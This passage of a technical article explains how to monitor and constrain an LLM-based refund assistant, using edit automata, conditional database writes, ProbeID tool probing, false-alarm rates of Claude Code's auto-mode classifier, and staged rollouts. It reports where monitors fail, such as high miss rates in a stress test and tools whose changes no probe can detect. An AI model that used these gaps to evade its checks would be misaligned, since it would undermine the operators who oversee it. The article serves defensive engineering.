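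A run-time monitor also cannot check secrecy directly, because whether a reply reveals a secret can depend on what the assistant would have said in other circumstances. Suppose a customer asks about somebody else's order, and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss that order. If it would have said "no such order" had the order not existed, the customer has learned that the order is real. The monitor observes only the actual reply, so it cannot compare the two. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as never loading another customer's records during a session, but this may also block harmless requests.

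Many monitors can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions until it has confirmed that the whole series is allowed, then carry them all out, much as a database handles a transaction.

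An edit automaton can enforce rules that a run may break for a while and then satisfy. For example, the shop might require an entry in its accounts for every refund. If the assistant pays first and writes the entry afterwards, the run breaks the rule in between. The automaton can hold the payment until the entry exists, or write the entry itself.

Holding an action back works only if nobody outside the system has to respond to it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email until it has seen the reply. The refund assistant's monitor can delay a payment, but it cannot hold back a question that the customer has to answer before the assistant can continue.

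*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. One of its example rules forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking logins, even if it cannot prevent the failure. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. This is also a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

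The 60-second deadline for answering customers has the same problem. A monitor that can insert actions could send "a member of staff will reply soon" after 59 seconds, which would meet the rule as written but might not help the customer.

| Requirement | Safety property? | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund exceeds $200 | Yes | Block the refund |
| No refund comes before a reported return | Yes | Block the refund |
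| The assistant never refunds an order that staff have already refunded | Yes | Observe the staff refund and block the assistant's |
| Every refund has an entry in the accounts, though the entry may come later | No | Hold the refund until the entry exists |
| Every customer gets an answer within 60 seconds | Yes | Send a stock reply, but not make the model answer sooner |
| Every customer eventually gets an answer | No | Enforce a deadline instead |
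| No reply reveals another customer's order | No | Enforce a stricter rule about which records the assistant loads |
| No refund goes to a customer who kept the goods | Yes | Little, because it cannot observe the parcel |

A rule can have the right form and still be impossible for the monitor to enforce, as the last requirement shows. The monitor can compare a refund with the order-lookup tool's reply, but it cannot tell whether that reply is true.

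Developers can also apply rules about the order of actions while a model is still writing a tool call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that does this so that the model's calls comply with the rules.

All these mechanisms depend on correct rules. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them relied on the policy author being honest and did not address mistakes in the policy. If somebody types the refund cap as $2,000 instead of $200, the monitor will enforce the $2,000 cap.

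### Between the check and the action

A monitor can apply the right rule and still allow a bad action if it checks too early. For example, if an employee refunds an order by hand just after the assistant looks it up, a monitor that checked before the refund could allow the assistant to issue a second one.

Rashidi describes a similarly structured security flaw in Claude Code that has since been patched. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had answered the prompt about whether they trusted the project.

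*Mind the Gap* tested defences against this problem on 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, using the model GPT-4o. The researchers judged that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if something changed between two steps. They tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the plans that the agent actually made.
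- Fusing two tool calls into one operation removed the model's thinking time between them. With all three defences in place, this cut the gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is about three fewer runs, which could be chance. The shorter gap is better evidence that the defences help, although something can still change in 0.08 seconds. The monitor probably did badly because it relied on labels that a language model had assigned from the tools' descriptions alone, without knowing the user's request.

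Agents that use a browser have a longer gap between reading a page and acting on it, because the model may take 5 to 15 seconds to plan each step. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed during planning. In one task, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The page showed $500 when the agent read it and $700 by the time the agent clicked "buy". All ten agents failed on changes of this kind. Three handled changes to the page's layout, because they selected a button by its identity instead of its position on the screen.

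Jiang and colleagues then added a check immediately before each action. The browser records changes to the page while the model plans, and ordinary code cancels the action if it finds a relevant change. They tested this on one agent in 14 cases, running each ten times. The agent failed at least once in every case without the check and never failed with it. Warning the model in its prompt that pages can change made no measurable difference.

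The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. It can also stop an agent unnecessarily, since an advertisement that refreshes may count as a change.

### Putting the condition in the write

Developers can close the gap completely when a single database holds both the facts to check and the record to change. The refund assistant could claim an order with one database command:

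```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = true
WHERE id = 4417 AND returned = true AND refunded = false
```

The database tests the conditions and changes the record as one operation, so nobody can alter that record in between. If the command changes no record, the assistant issues no refund. Staff who issue refunds by hand have to use the same command, or the record will not show those refunds.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with others on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access. In one set of tests, they forced a change at the worst moment. When the program checked first and wrote afterwards, 45.5% of all decisions led to an unsafe write, the same as with no check. When the condition was part of the write, none of 3,520 decisions did.

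In other tests, where changes arrived at random times, the separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because few changes fell within the short gap between the check and the write. A separate check may therefore look reliable in ordinary testing, but it gives no protection against somebody who can time a change to fall inside that gap.

Some systems use a version check, which blocks the write if the record has changed in any way since the agent read it. This is safe, but in the forced tests it blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change, while the written conditions blocked none. For the refund assistant, a version check would block a refund if somebody had only corrected the spelling of the customer's name.

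Written conditions cover only the dangers their author thought of. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions did not mention, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it. The conditional write stopped none of them, and the version check stopped three. Developers might therefore use a version check for rare, serious actions and written conditions for routine ones.

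The program has to record the version number itself rather than rely on the number the model copies into its request. In tests that used the model's copy, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes because models sometimes copied the number wrongly. These models were small, and larger ones may copy more reliably, but developers have no reason to depend on that.

The message a program returns after blocking an action also affects whether the model tries it again. Models retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when the message reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy of the record, but in only 1.6% when it named the failed condition and gave the current value. The refund assistant should therefore receive a message such as "refund blocked: staff refunded this order at 14:05".

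Putting a condition in the write works less well when the facts it depends on are in another company's system. In the forced tests, a program that requested authorisation from a separate service and then wrote to its own database made unsafe writes in 9.1% of decisions, because the service could withdraw its approval before the write. The refund assistant has the same weakness with returns, because the `returned` field holds only what the order-lookup tool last reported.

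The payment also happens outside the shop's database. If the assistant sends a payment request and gets no reply, the payment may still have gone through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns that retrying after such a timeout can duplicate the action, and proposes checking whether the first attempt took effect. The assistant should therefore look for the payment in the payment company's records before it tries again. Many payment services also accept a unique label with each request and ignore a second request with the same label.

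### Probing a tool's behaviour

The shop can test the outside firm's order-lookup tool by sending it queries with known answers and checking whether the answers have changed. The shop cannot put a condition inside the tool, and a hash of the tool's definition does not cover the code behind it.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a formal test. When a developer first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it a set of valid queries (probes) and stores the replies as a trusted reference. Later it resends some of the probes, chosen at random and not revealed in advance. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, then scores each new reply against the stored one from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). The average score is the tool's distance from the reference.

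Several tools may have the trusted tool's name and description, because anyone can copy them. In that case, ProbeID picks the tool with the smallest distance from the reference. It abstains if even that tool is too far away, or if two tools' distances are too similar to choose between them. The developer can then investigate before the agent relies on the wrong tool.

The probes are chosen at random because a tool designed to deceive could otherwise answer the known probes correctly and everything else incorrectly.

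Chen and colleagues give a bound on the number of probes, m, that ProbeID needs in order to pick the right tool with probability at least 1 − δ:

```
m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)
```

Here, n is the number of genuine tools and k is the number of impostors. The margin, γ, is the smallest amount by which a wrong tool's true average distance exceeds the right tool's. The bound assumes that the right tool is among the candidates and that the probes are independent.

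The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For one tool, the probability that the measured average is at least ε away from the true one is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The probability that any of the n + k tools is that far off is at most n + k times that limit. If every measurement is less than γ/2 from its true value, the right tool must come out nearest. Setting ε to γ/2 and keeping the total probability below δ gives the bound.

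With a margin of 0.5, ten candidates and δ = 0.05:

```
m > (2/0.25) × ln(20/0.05)
  = 8 × ln 400
  ≈ 47.9
```

ProbeID therefore needs to send 48 probes to each of the ten tools. Adding more impostors makes little difference, since 100 candidates would need only 67 probes each. Smaller margins require many more probes, with ten candidates needing 1,199 each at a margin of 0.1.

These figures apply when ProbeID has to pick a tool. If it may abstain, it needs about four times as many probes (192 in the first example) to guarantee that it recognises the right one.

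The refund assistant has only one order-lookup tool, so the shop only needs to check whether that tool still matches the reference. By the same reasoning, 30 probes are enough for a margin of 0.5. If the tool always gives the same reply to the same query, the shop can use a more sensitive test and treat any difference as a warning. Thirty random probes would then miss a change that affects 10% of possible queries only about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

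### What the probes found and missed

Chen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same queries to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their replies even though the researchers had pinned the servers' versions. Three were weather tools with legitimate new content. Another three changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation, because the pinned package accepted a range of versions of a dependency. The seventh recommended pages of documentation, and by day 55 its replies had nothing in common with the originals. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these cases.

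In another test of ProbeID, an agent attempted 16 tasks after some of its tools had been replaced with altered versions. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. Its task success score was perfect both times, so a team monitoring only that score would have missed the wrong values.

All the remaining errors came from two tools whose changes no probe could detect. One stored data between calls, and the probes queried data that nobody had created. The other accepted only seven different probes, none of which triggered the change. Such tools pass no matter how many probes ProbeID sends. ProbeID also misses a tool that copies private data elsewhere while giving correct replies.

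Suppose the shop probes the order-lookup tool with old, completed orders because their details no longer change. If the outside firm starts counting printed postage labels as returns, every probe will still get the expected reply. To catch the change, the shop would need a test order with a printed label and no returned parcel. Someone therefore has to ask which changes would cost the shop money and design probes for them.

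Probing also takes time. A full check in this study used up to 512 calls per tool and could take minutes on a slow server. The shop could run one every night, but not before every refund. Probes must be safe to repeat, so the shop should never use them on the refund function.

### When most alerts are false

A rule in ordinary code gives the same answer every time, but some monitors have to make a judgement, such as whether a refund looks suspicious. Even an accurate monitor of this kind produces mostly false alarms if bad actions are rare.

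Suppose that 10 of the assistant's 10,000 actions in a day are bad, and that a monitor detects 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

```
real alerts     10 × 0.95       =   9.5
false alerts    9,990 × 0.01    =  99.9
share real      9.5 / 109.4     ≈   9%
```

About ten in eleven alerts are false. If each takes five minutes to check, someone at the shop spends nine hours a day reviewing alerts, mostly for refunds that were fine. People who do this tend to stop looking closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, which develops when users have to approve one action after another.

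In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier, itself a language model, judges the coding agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. The blog gu-log (2026) summarises the company's published error rates. The classifier's first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of a sample of 10,000 actions from real use, and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than it should. Adding a second stage, which re-examines what the first flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

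An independent stress test produced much worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, testers gave the agent 128 routine maintenance scenarios, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode failed to block 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%), and it blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. A language model labelled the actions and people checked the labels. Some labels may be disputable, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

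Zheng and colleagues cite another study, which applied general monitoring rules to recorded agent runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

The last column of this table shows the share of alerts that would be real if 10 in 10,000 cases were bad, calculated from these rates.

| Monitor and test | Bad cases missed | Good cases flagged | Share of alerts that would be real |
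|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only, Anthropic's tests | 6.6% | 8.5% | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages, Anthropic's tests | 17% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Auto mode, stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| General monitoring rules, AgentDojo | 29.9% | 29.3% | 0.2% |

The same product appears in three rows with very different results, so a shop should not rely on a supplier's error rates without testing the monitor on its own requests. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

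A monitor can still be better than manual approval by users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual approval on every measure, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it made the relevant comparison, between the monitor and the users it would replace. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

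The shop can increase the share of alerts that are real by monitoring only a smaller group of actions in which bad ones are more common. Suppose that 8 of the 10 bad actions are among the day's 500 largest refunds. If the 95% monitor examines only those refunds, it produces about 7.6 real alerts and 4.9 false ones, so 61% are real. It can't catch the other two bad actions, but they involve less money.

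The response to an alert should also depend on how often alerts are wrong. If nine in ten are false, refusing every flagged refund would deny many honest customers their money. Delaying the refund for an hour while somebody checks it is a minor inconvenience to them, and the shop keeps the money if the alert was right. Alerts are much less useful if they arrive after the refund has been paid.

### Releasing changes in stages

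Staged rollout can reveal faults that are hard to recognise in any single action but obvious when many actions are compared. The operator releases a change to a small share of machines or users, compares their results with everyone else's, and continues only if nothing looks wrong. Otherwise, the operator restores the previous version (a rollback).

Cloudflare rebuilt its release process after an outage in November 2025 and another on December 5, and reported in 2026 that it had finished the work. A new internal system called Snapstone bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the health of the network, and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare already released software this way. Teams could do the same for configuration, but each had to set it up itself, and many had not done so consistently.

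Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. New versions of Workers, its service for running customers' code, go to customers on the free plan first. In one week, the company started more than 50 such releases, so gradual releases can still be frequent.

The shop can also limit the effect of faults in the refund assistant by sending each change to a small share of traffic first. At 10,000 requests a day, a fault that the shop catches after 30 minutes affects about 208 requests if all traffic received the change, but only about two if 1% did.

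But those two requests are also the shop's only evidence after 30 minutes. Two are enough to notice a fault that breaks every request. If the fault causes a wrong refund in one request out of 100, the shop needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. That takes three days with 1% of traffic, or about seven hours with 10%. Cloudflare has so much traffic that a small share provides plenty of evidence within seconds, but a small shop has to choose between exposing more customers and waiting longer.

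The shop can avoid part of this trade-off by running the new version alongside the old one on every request, without letting the new one pay anything, and comparing the refunds each would have issued. This reveals differences quickly and puts no money at risk, but it cannot show how customers would have replied to the new version's messages.

Error messages and slow replies reveal a crash, but an assistant that pays wrong refunds may reply quickly and produce no error messages. The shop should therefore also track the share of requests that end in a refund, the average refund amount, and how often staff have to step in.

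### Falling back to the last good configuration

Cloudflare's systems now keep using the last configuration that worked if they cannot read a new one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no earlier version is available, each service either keeps running without the feature or stops, depending on which does less harm. Cloudflare says a file like the one that caused the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the problem.

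The refund assistant could treat its limit in the same way:

```
new = config.get("refund_limit")
if is_number(new) and 0 <= new <= 100:
    last_good = new
else:
    alert_developers(new)
limit = last_good
```

If somebody deletes the entry or types a word instead of a number, the assistant continues with the previous limit. It has no previous limit when it first starts, so `last_good` should begin at 0, which makes the assistant refuse all refunds. Without the alert, the assistant could use an old limit unnoticed for months.

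This code catches only values that break the contract. If somebody types 10 instead of 100, the new limit is still valid, but the assistant will refuse many refunds that customers are owed. A staged rollout could reveal the mistake, because refusals would rise only among the customers who received the new limit.

Order records have to be live, so a fallback is not suitable for them. If the order-lookup tool stops responding, the assistant should pass the request to a member of staff.

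Rollback also cannot undo what has already happened outside the system. The shop can restore the old limit in seconds, but it would have to ask customers to return money they received by mistake. The shop also needs a way to restore the limit during an emergency. Cloudflare uses its own products to protect its internal tools, so an outage could lock its engineers out of the systems they needed for repairs. The company has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised emergency procedures in April 2026.

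The shop can roll out its own changes to the refund limit, help pages, prompt and model version in stages. It can't do this with the outside firm's changes to the order-lookup tool, which may affect every request at once, so it has to watch for a sudden change in behaviour instead.

Suppose 30% of lookups normally report a returned parcel, or about 125 of the 417 lookups in an average hour. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 20. If the firm begins to count printed postage labels as returns and the share rises to 45%, the hourly number rises to about 188. An alarm on this number would go off within about an hour, whereas the warehouse manager's weekly check might take several days to catch the change. But the number would also rise after Christmas, when many people return presents, so the alarm should make the assistant hold new refunds while somebody checks a few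 reported returns against the shelves.
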